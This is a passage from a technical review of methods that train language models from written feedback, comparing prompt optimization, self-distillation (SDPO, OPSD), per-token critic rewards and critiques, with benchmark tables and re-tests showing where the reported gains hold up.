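| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
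| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| PUPA (consulting another model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | – |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | – |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and scored 6 points higher on average across all six. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, while GRPO used 24,000.

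The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. GEPA's largest gains came on multi-step systems whose original prompts left out a lot. In HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search called only for a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version adds that the query should look for related documents that the first search missed. The model could already write such a query once told what was needed.

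No comparable instruction would enable the Llama generator to track five people's nested claims without mistakes. That takes practice, which changes the weights. The results on AIME 2025, the only task where GRPO beat GEPA, fit this account. So does Feedback Descent's best result in the RLTF experiments, 8.25 on LitBench, which was higher than both versions of GRPO. A prompt can describe what a judge of stories likes. However, Feedback Descent scored 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model's 5.71.

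The comparison in the RLTF paper also gave Feedback Descent a short run and few training examples. Song and colleagues had to reimplement the method because no code was public, and ran it for five rounds of improvement, whereas the molecule search ran for 1,000 steps. They used 200 training examples for each puzzle, while the methods that change weights had 19,800. They report that more examples made little difference, but they do not report a longer run.

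An improved prompt has practical advantages where it works. People can read it and use it with models whose weights they can't change. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by 9 points.

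## Feedback turned into a signal for every token: SDPO and Composer 2.5

RLTF has the generator write a second answer and trains on that. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, needs only the first answer. The model recomputes the probability of each token in that answer with the feedback added to its context, and training discourages the tokens that become less likely. Every token gets its own advantage, even when every answer in the group is wrong. The first results were impressive, and by May a commercial coding model used a related technique. Later tests on new problems were much less favorable.

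### How SDPO works

1. The generator writes several answers to a question.
2. The environment runs or checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The trainer builds a longer prompt from the question and the feedback. A correct answer from the same group can also serve as feedback on the failed ones.
4. The same model, given this longer prompt, computes a probability for each token of the original answer. In this role it is the teacher, and with the question alone it is the student.
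5. The trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

The fourth step is cheap because the model only scores text that already exists, which is much faster than writing a new answer. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = Σ over positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)

The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Written as reinforcement learning, the same update gives each possible next token the advantage

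advantage = log(P(token, given question and feedback) / P(token, given question alone))

For the program that crashed on an empty list, the error message might change the probabilities for the start of the function's body as follows.

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.60 | 0.15 | log(0.25) = −1.39 |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.80 | log(2.67) = +0.98 |
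| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | log(0.5) = −0.69 |

The KL divergence at this position is 0.61. Training makes `return` less likely and `if` more likely, although the generator never produced a program that starts with `if`. GRPO would give every token of the failed program the same advantage.

Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's token probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range, and were almost the same for the rest of the program.

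The score identifies the correct answers that can serve as feedback, but it doesn't appear in the formula for the advantage. The update doesn't check whether the teacher's changes would produce a better answer.

The teacher shares the student's weights, so it changes during training, which can make training unstable. When the teacher was always the latest version of the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8 per cent with a teacher frozen at the starting weights, and 49.3 and 50.6 per cent with two kinds of slowly changing teacher.

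### The original results

The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9 per cent to 48.8 per cent with SDPO and to 41.2 per cent with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried science questions and tool use. In these tests the environment returned only scores, and correct answers served as the feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6, and SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the SDPO-trained model chose the right option in 764 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and chose the wrong one.

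To separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of token-by-token detail, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer received the same value. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the content and the detail seem to have helped.

The gains grew with model size. SDPO was only slightly ahead of GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it fell behind with Qwen2.5-1.5B. This makes sense, because a model that misunderstands an error message is a poor teacher for itself. Hübotter and colleagues therefore tried a mixture:

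mixed advantage = 0.9 × GRPO advantage + 0.1 × SDPO advantage

If `return` in the example belonged to a failed answer with a GRPO advantage of −0.25, its mixed advantage would be 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−1.39) = −0.36. The mixture was clearly better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B and slightly worse for Qwen3-8B.

A separate experiment trained the model on one hard problem at a time, solely to solve that problem. For nine of the problems, 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B before this training had less than a 3 per cent chance of including a success. GRPO learns nothing until the first success, but SDPO can learn from each error message. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent attempts and 35.6 per cent for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. SDPO also solved one problem that the other two methods did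 not, after 321 attempts.

### Composer 2.5: hints at the faulty turn

A coding agent can write hundreds of thousands of tokens and make hundreds of tool calls in a single run. One bad call barely affects the final reward, so the reward is almost useless for identifying it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, dealt with this problem in a model it released in May 2026. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot.

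In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives a "Tool not found" error and carries on with valid calls. The trainer then inserts a short reminder of the available tools at the faulty turn, as a hint. With this hint in its context, the model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. For that turn only, training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. The model also continues to train on an ordinary reward for the whole run.

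Unlike in SDPO, the hint affects one turn instead of the whole answer, and the reward still pushes the model towards finishing the task. Cursor used such hints for coding style and communication as well as for tool calls.

Cursor's announcement doesn't report how much the hints contributed on their own. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, among other changes, so its overall improvement doesn't show how much the hints helped. Cursor also doesn't explain how it chooses the turns or writes the hints.

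*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method, which looks back over an agent's whole run, selects the actions that contributed to the failure, and applies self-distillation only to those actions. On two benchmarks for agents that use tools, this beat feedback on every turn by up to 13.6 points on average, and each training step took less than half the time. The comparison supports choosing the turns carefully, but it doesn't show how much hints add to an ordinary reward.

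### The re-test on new problems

SDPO's programming experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems. During training, the model's programs ran against half of each problem's test cases, and the final evaluation used all of them. The model could therefore do well by learning the solutions to these particular problems.

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in October, training on half of the problems and holding out the other half. They trained each model four times with each method, for 200 steps. The table shows changes in percentage points.

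| Model | GRPO, held-out problems | SDPO, held-out problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The last column shows that the programs written by SDPO-trained models usually solved the training problems properly, rather than just passing particular test cases. But the skill didn't carry over to other problems, and the models also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem. Both results are probably because the teacher's prompt often contains a correct program for the same problem, so learning to match the teacher moves the model towards that program.

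The re-test also reproduced SDPO's original lead. After 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models, by 48.6 to 43.8 per cent on Qwen3-8B, for example. But GRPO kept improving and overtook SDPO on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps. By step 200, GRPO led on Qwen3-8B by 50.9 to 48.9 per cent, and Olmo was the only model that still did better on the training problems with SDPO.

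Each half had only about 65 problems, so one problem is worth 1.5 points. Qwen3-14B's loss of 0.5 points with SDPO is effectively no change, but Olmo's loss of 9.9 is hard to attribute to chance. Training on so few problems also makes memorization more likely, and SDPO might do better with thousands. Still, GRPO training on the same problems improved performance on new ones.

The original paper notes that Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO scored 48.8 per cent, above Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5 on the public leaderboard. The overlap also undermines this comparison, because Qwen3-8B had practised on the test problems.

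### Losses in other subjects

The original science and tool-use experiments kept training and test questions apart, but each model was tested in the subject it had trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. The last two columns give the average change across the four subjects not used in training.

| Training subject | Before training | SDPO | GRPO | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
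|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO usually learned the subject it was trained on faster than GRPO did, but their final scores on the training subject averaged about the same, at 66.1 per cent for SDPO and 67.0 for GRPO. Chemistry was the only subject in which SDPO kept a clear lead. The four SDPO models trained on science all got worse outside their training subject. The one trained on physics fell from 57.9 to 12.5 per cent on tool use, although this figure varied widely between runs.

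Other experiments showed similar losses. In *DemoPSD* (2026), accuracy on unfamiliar graduate-level chemistry questions fell from 40.5 to 28.6 per cent during SDPO training. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO when a model was trained on several tasks in succession, and that SDPO training sometimes collapsed.

Hübotter and colleagues had found the opposite. After their programming experiment, the average score on four tests of other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4 per cent with SDPO and to 41.8 per cent with GRPO. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. In the re-test, SDPO's accuracy in several of the other subjects peaked early and then fell, so most of the decline would not have appeared in a short run.

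### Why a steady signal can point the wrong way

The direction that raises the expected score fastest is called the policy gradient. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that self-distillation would follow it if the teacher were ideal in a particular sense:

P(answer, ideal teacher) ∝ P(answer, student) × exp(score/β)

If β = 1 and the student is right 20 per cent of the time, the ideal teacher is right about 40 per cent of the time. Every correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor. The log ratio between student and teacher is then a constant minus score/β, so two answers get different updates only if their scores differ. A real teacher may also favor one particular correct program or a more confident style, and training then pushes the student towards those too.

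The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each method's first update on the training problems and the policy gradient on held-out problems. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.42 | +0.06 |

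SDPO's updates were nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. Self-distillation therefore provided the low-noise signal its developers had promised, but the updates helped little on new problems, or even hurt. The measurement covers only a small step from the untrained model, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy on held-out problems.

### When the teacher has a worked solution

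On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) is closely related to SDPO. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains in a review of these methods that OPSD works the same way, except that its teacher receives a worked solution instead of feedback on the attempt, and the teacher's weights stay frozen.

OPSD has a model teach itself from solutions, but its reported gains could have come from the solutions or from the teacher's use of thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. The teacher had this mode on, while the student wrote its training answers with it off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two factors separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking off.

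| Teacher's thinking mode | Given the solution | Given no solution | Given another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| Off | 19.5% | 20.4% | 19.1% |

The untrained model scored 19.3 per cent with thinking off and 63.1 per cent with it on. Training had mostly taught the model to use its existing thinking habits when thinking was off. The right solution helped no more than a wrong one. These runs also show that the gradient test can mislead, because their updates pointed away from the policy gradient even though accuracy rose sharply.

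Qiu and Agarwal (2026) reached the same conclusion with three sizes of Qwen3 in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an audit dated October 15. At the end of the main runs, students whose teacher did not have the solution were ahead of those whose teacher did by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, although the 1.4-point difference could be chance.

Qiu and Agarwal also examined where the supplied solution stops being useful. On problems that the untrained models had failed 12 times, the teacher solved between 41 and 64 per cent with the solution and at most 3 per cent without it. The solution also made the teacher better at reaching a valid answer from a faulty partial solution. But when asked whether partial solutions were correct so far, the teacher identified only 13 to 26 per cent of the faulty ones. Self-distillation requires the model to notice what is wrong with an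 attempt, and a model can evidently use the supplied solution to finish a problem without doing so.

### Lost backtracking

Training from worked solutions did more harm when the student was a thinking model. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues trained five thinking models with OPSD. All five lost accuracy on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

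A control experiment suggests that the solution is the cause. Qwen3-1.7B started at 37.2 per cent. Distillation from the larger Qwen3-8B raised its score to 39.2, but when that teacher was given the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0. It fell to 30.8 when the teacher was a copy of Qwen3-1.7B that had the solution.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that having the solution makes the teacher overconfident about how to proceed. A student working on a hard problem needs to recheck steps and try other approaches, and it often signals this with words such as "wait" and "but". A teacher that has the solution gives these words a low probability. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the log ratio for a "but" was −12.7, meaning the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. In the control experiment, "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 uses per 1,000 tokens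 when the larger teacher had the solution, but hardly changed when it didn't.

The damage appeared mainly when the models could write very long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they got to the point sooner. At 32,000 tokens and above, the extra length no longer helped them. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved that the missing words caused the loss.

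Their teachers were given worked solutions rather than error messages, but SDPO seems to have the same weakness. *STEPS* (2026) reports testing more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a related method on long mathematical reasoning, with accuracy declining and answers getting shorter. Hübotter and colleagues had presented shorter answers as an advantage and described "Hmm" and "Wait" as filler. That may be fair for a four-option chemistry question, but on a competition problem those words can mark where the model catches a mistake.

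Teachers given only the final answer did less damage than teachers given the full solution. Kaur and colleagues say Composer 2.5 may benefit from giving its teacher only short hints, but they did not test this.

### Where the gains hold up

SDPO's developers do not seem to have replied publicly to these tests. The tests do not affect some of their results, including the experiment on single hard problems, because the purpose there was to solve the problem the model was training on. SDPO also kept its lead in chemistry and often learned faster at the start.

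Changing the teacher's target can also help. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, which reduces the influence of preferences that come from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the untrained model. With thinking on throughout, models trained this way finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained Qwen3 models, while those trained with standard OPSD finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Without the solution, the teacher would have been identical to the student and could have taught it nothing, so the gain must have depended on the solution.

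Other methods keep the score in the update, as Composer 2.5 does. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) adds self-distillation to reinforcement learning, but only for answers with a positive advantage, and phases it out during training. It beat GRPO on all six benchmarks tested. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses self-distillation when every sampled answer fails and shifts to the scores once the generator begins to succeed. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 70.3 per cent on four science subjects, 4.6 points above SDPO and 13.6 above GRPO.

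The lead over GRPO may be partly due to a weak baseline. The lead implies that GRPO averaged 56.7 per cent, but Adhinarta and colleagues got 67.1 per cent from GRPO in their re-test with the same model and subjects. SDPO did most of its damage outside these subjects, and *I-SDPO* reports no tests there. The case for self-distillation is therefore stronger when it supplements a score than when it replaces one, but the evidence so far comes mostly from small models.

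### Text2Grad: marking passages of the answer

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses another method to turn comments into rewards for each token. A trained critic writes a comment and then lists the good and bad passages of the answer. Each token in a good passage gets a reward of +1, each token in a bad one gets −1, and the rest get 0.

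To train this critic, GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a critique and marks the passages that the critique supports. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights learns to produce both the critique and the marks. The generator then trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Leaving out PPO's baseline, the advantage of a token is roughly

advantage = Σ 0.95^distance × reward

where the sum runs over the token itself and all later ones, and distance is the number of tokens in between. A bad token ten places ahead therefore contributes −0.60, because the earlier words may have led to the mistake.

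In one case, a program has to check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The generator's program never joins them. The critique identifies the two missing checks, the critic marks the faulty line as bad, and the generator learns to write a version that passes the tests. When trained instead with a single negative score for the whole program, the generator keeps making the mistake.

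Wang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own version of ILF, using Llama generators with 8 billion weights. The summarization task used the same 5,000 Reddit posts as the original ILF experiments.

| Training | Programs correct | Summaries: overlap with human ones (ROUGE-L) | Question answering: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | – | 22.6% |
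| Single score (PPO) | 62.5% | 0.262 | 32.4% |
| ILF | 62.3% | 0.259 | 30.1% |
| Text2Grad, marks without written reasoning | 59.2% | 0.275 | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 66.1% | 0.291 | 34.7% |

In the fourth row, GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining what was good or bad about the answer. On programming, this was worse than no training. Marking more of the text also hurt summaries. When the labels covered about 70 per cent of a summary's tokens instead of about 30, the overlap with human summaries fell to 0.196, because many of the marked words had nothing to do with quality.

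The programming evaluation used benchmarks separate from the training problems, unlike SDPO's main experiment. Anyone can also read which passages the critic rewarded and why. But on summaries, only 58 per cent of the tokens that the critic marked as bad were also bad according to GPT-4o's labels, compared with 84 per cent on code. The generator's rewards come entirely from this critic, and no test suite or known answer corrects its mistakes.

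Marking passages also doesn't give the generator anything to write instead. SDPO raises the probability of tokens that the generator didn't choose, but Text2Grad can only reward or penalize the ones it did. This is a problem when a summary omits something. In one of the Text2Grad paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The missing words can't be marked, so the penalty falls on "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are in the summary. Most of the human comments on these posts in the ILF experiments were about such omissions.

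## What a critique needs to say: location, reason and answer

The re-tests of self-distillation suggest that a worked solution can be poor feedback, even though it contains what a reader would need to find the mistake. To find out why, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured how a model's predictions change just after an actual error when the model is shown either the reference solution or a critique written from it.

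### Measuring the change at an error

Three open models, with 1.7, 7 and 32 billion weights, wrote solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles and to mathematics problems at two levels of difficulty. In the wrong solutions, a grading model marked the sentences where the reasoning failed, and the researchers kept a mark only if GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both agreed with it. Each model then processed its own wrong solutions again with extra text in its context and computed a probability for every token, as the teacher does in SDPO.

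Any long text in the context changes the predictions a little. The researchers therefore repeated the rereading with unrelated text of the same kind (another problem's reference solution, or a critique of another problem's solution) and subtracted its effect. They took two measurements over the 20 tokens after the first marked error:

- Location is the size of the change in the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. It should be larger at the error than elsewhere.
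- Correction is the change in the log-probability of the tokens the model had written. It should be negative at the error, because the faulty reasoning should become less likely.

Both are relative to correct sentences earlier in the same solution:

standardized change = (change after the error − mean change after correct sentences) / standard deviation after correct sentences

Suppose a comment lowers the log-probability by 0.05 on average after correct sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and by 0.15 after the error. The standardized change after the error is then −1. A final adjustment sets the expected value for a random correct sentence to zero.

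| Model and text in view | Puzzles: location | Correction | Easier maths: location | Correction | Harder maths: location | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, its own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.25 | −0.14 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.99 | −0.90 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
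| Olmo-3-32B, reference solution | +0.09 | −0.41 | +0.21 | −0.09 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Olmo-3-32B, its own critique | +0.47 | −0.01 | +0.54 | −0.39 | +0.40 | −0.42 |
| Olmo-3-32B, GPT-5.2's critique | +0.76 | −0.43 | +0.96 | −0.50 | +1.20 | −0.62 |

Showing the models the reference solution hardly changed their predictions at their errors. The main exception is Olmo-3-32B on the puzzles, where the reference made the faulty text less likely by about as much as GPT-5.2's critique did. On the harder mathematics, the reference made Qwen3-1.7B slightly more confident in its mistakes. GPT-5.2's critiques produced both effects in every setting.

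GPT-5.2 wrote these critiques and also helped to approve the error marks, so the two might agree because the same model was involved in both. The location result also held on solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. On those solutions, two Qwen2.5 models scored +1.25 and +0.80 with a critique from GPT-5, and +0.18 and +0.27 with the reference.

The critique also changed what the models were likely to write next. On the puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became Qwen3-1.7B's most likely next word at 23.9 per cent of the tokens examined after errors and 7.7 per cent of those after correct sentences. When the model was given the reference, both figures were 4.9 per cent. Kaur and colleagues found that training from worked solutions can suppress these words, so a critique may avoid some of that damage.

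### Finding the error by writing

Maniparambil and colleagues explain the difference by saying that finding an error is a search, which means comparing the solution with the reference step by step until they disagree. Unlike a model that only computes probabilities for existing text, a model that writes a critique carries out this comparison, and the written result can then guide the next reading.

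In a test of how well critics find errors, each critic received the problem, the wrong solution and the reference, and listed up to five errors, each with a short quotation and a reason. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a marked error in 57 to 67 per cent of the wrong solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B did so in 22 to 27 per cent, and Qwen3-1.7B, critiquing its own solutions, in 18 to 21 per cent.

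The last figure is weak evidence that the small model can search for errors at all. Its solutions are about 500 sentences long, so five quotations placed at random would come this close to any one error about a tenth of the time. Most of the large effects in the table depend on a stronger model having done the search. Comparing Olmo-3-32B with itself is fairer because the model and the reference are the same in both cases. Writing a critique first raised its location measure from between 0.09 and 0.21 to between 0.40 and 0.54.

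Writing a critique may not be the only way to find mistakes. Tyen and colleagues, who tested finding and fixing errors separately, also trained a classifier that could locate mistakes without generating text.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes a second problem with reference solutions. A reference usually takes a different route from the model's solution and uses different wording, so the teacher lowers the probability of nearly every token, even in an entirely correct solution. When the solution does contain an error, the drop in probability caused by the error is hard to distinguish from the drop caused by the difference in wording.

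### Quotation and explanation

For each error, these critiques include a quotation to show where it is and a reason why it is wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues removed one part at a time from GPT-5.2's critiques and repeated the measurements with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Part of the critique in view | Puzzles: location | Correction | Easier maths: location | Correction | Harder maths: location | Correction |
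|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation and reason | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.99 | −0.90 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Quotation only | +0.71 | −0.16 | +0.94 | −0.39 | +0.69 | −0.27 |
| Reason only | +0.48 | −0.47 | +0.75 | −0.58 | +0.61 | −0.30 |

The quotation alone kept nearly all of the location effect but less than half of the correction on average. The reason alone kept about two-thirds of the correction. The two parts overlap, since a reason such as "the residue is still defined here" also indicates which step it is about, and the reasons alone kept most of the location effect. On the harder mathematics, removing either part weakened the correction by about the same amount.

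The reasons mattered even more with a larger teacher. When Qwen3-8B reread the same solutions with only the quotations, the correction was −0.22 on the easier mathematics, close to zero on the harder set and +0.21 on the puzzles. The model identified the quoted passages but did not treat them as wrong. One likely cause is that quoting a faulty sentence puts it into the context a second time, and language models tend to repeat text they have just read.

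### Small tests of use and training

These measurements concern predictions, and better predictions at an error do not necessarily lead to better answers. A small test used 55 wrong solutions by Olmo-3-32B to 39 of the harder mathematics problems. The model critiqued each solution with the reference in view. The researchers then cut the solution at the first sentence the critique had flagged, inserted the comment with a cue to correct the reasoning, and let the model continue. On the 19 problems the model had failed eight times, 9.3 per cent of the continuations were correct, compared with 4.3 per cent in a control with only the cue. However, the control cut every solution at a fixed depth, so some of the gain may come from restarting at a better place.

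Maniparambil and colleagues added a critique-based term to GRPO that applies to the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with up to eight characters and tested it on 300 larger ones.

| Training | Larger puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques from GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| GRPO with a teacher that sees the reference | 56.7% |
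| The same, with the model's own critiques | 59.3% |
| The same, with critiques from GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |

The third row doesn't fit the argument well, because a teacher that sees the reference helped training as much as the critiques did, even though it had seemed to give almost no signal at the errors. Using both gave the best results, but with 300 test puzzles the smaller differences could be chance. This run critiqued wrong answers only in groups that also contained a right one. The only test on all-wrong groups used four puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed 64 times each. GRPO solved one of them by luck, and training with critiques solved two of the other three.

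Writing the critiques added modestly to training time. It took 6 per cent of each training step's time when the model was its own critic and about a fifth when GPT-5 mini wrote them, and much of that fifth was spent waiting for replies.

Every critic in these experiments had the reference solution, so the results show that a critique puts known information into a form the model can use more easily. They give no evidence that a model can find its own errors unaided.

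### Error messages, solutions and the original attempt

Programming tasks provide feedback without a critic, and Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds in SDPO. The environment output is the error message or failed test. A successful solution is one the same model wrote in another attempt at the same problem. In the table below, the second column gives the teacher's accuracy when it wrote new programs with access to the feedback, and the third shows how often those programs produced the same output as the original failed program.

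| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Same output as before | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Successful solution | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Adding error messages to successful solutions did not change the teacher's accuracy but raised the student's by 5.7 points. SDPO's standard prompt includes the error message only when no successful solution is available, so the messages probably helped by providing feedback on problems the model had not yet solved. The training and test problems were the same here too, which favors feedback containing a solution to the same problem.

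Showing the original attempt as well made the teacher repeat the earlier failure three times as often and made the trained student's answers less varied. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a stronger case of the same tendency in small models that use software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the models repeated the call token for token on 19 per cent of items, compared with none beforehand. Nearly all of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, which outweighed whatever the models learned from the error message.

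Kara and Ersoy made use of this tendency to copy. Their critic, which also sees the reference, copies the correct steps of a solution word for word, replaces the first wrong step with a right one and continues to the end. The copied steps lead the teacher to assign high probability to what the student got right, and the critique omits the wrong step, so the teacher can't copy it. Two simpler formats failed. When the critic quoted the wrong step in full before correcting it, the teacher favored the wrong step. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", without copying the step, the teacher lowered the probability of correct text.

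Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.8 per cent on test problems after training with these critiques, 30.6 per cent with reference solutions and 19.7 per cent with GRPO. There were only 30 test problems, and each figure is the best reached during training. The lead over GRPO may partly come from running the teacher with thinking mode on and the student with it off. Adhinarta and colleagues found that this difference alone could account for large gains. It can't explain the lead over reference solutions, because the critique and reference-solution versions both had it.

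### When models do not act on correct feedback

A correct critique can still fail to improve an answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini commented on each attempt and could see the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter removed the final answer from its comments. The researchers compared the models' accuracy with the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback.

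All five models levelled off below the target, usually after two to four rounds of quick improvement. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, even the best remained 15 to 25 points short, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. Better comments still helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

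Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures that remained when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with and without extended thinking. On four sets of questions, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 per cent of them to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96 per cent of its labels. The researchers call the failure to use good feedback "resistance", but the term also covers cases in which a model lacks the skill to follow the comment. When the task was multiplication under unfamiliar rules, no model scored above 20 per cent.

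Overconfidence did not explain the failures, and neither did familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning. Different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already known to be wrong improved the results, which suggests that the models failed partly because they repeated wrong answers.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write short texts that met exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, so the feedback was always correct. The models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0 per cent, so the best models now have little trouble using feedback this simple.

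Smaller models often fail. Qwen3-8B, the generator in many of the training experiments above, succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time, and only 9.6 per cent when it had to hit an exact length. Size did not reliably predict success, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights reached 75.8 per cent and Qwen3-32B reached 56.0. Between 79 and 90 per cent of failed runs, depending on the kind of requirement, included a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier drafts from the conversation usually stopped the repetition in the main test, but it raised final success by only 5 to 11 percentage points.

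Models can also break something else when they follow a comment. *Seq@K* (2026) found that revisions that addressed every point in the feedback still often failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found the same problem in research agents, which took up most comments on their reports but disturbed other passages and citations. Comments still help on balance. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one.

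These failures also affect training, because CTRL gives no reward for an accurate comment that the generator cannot use. This further encourages the critic to include the solution in its critique.

### Comments that reveal the answer

The known answer is the easiest thing to include in a comment, and it seems to act mainly as a verdict on whether the solution is right. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones by how the teacher's predictions changed. On the mathematics problems, it ranked a right solution above a wrong one 69 to 85 per cent of the time when the teacher had seen only the answer, and 57 to 65 per cent when it had seen the full reference. Comparing final answers is easy but doesn't show which step went wrong. This fits Zhang and colleagues' tests on unsolved questions, in which adding the correct answer to the comment "incorrect"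 hardly helped.

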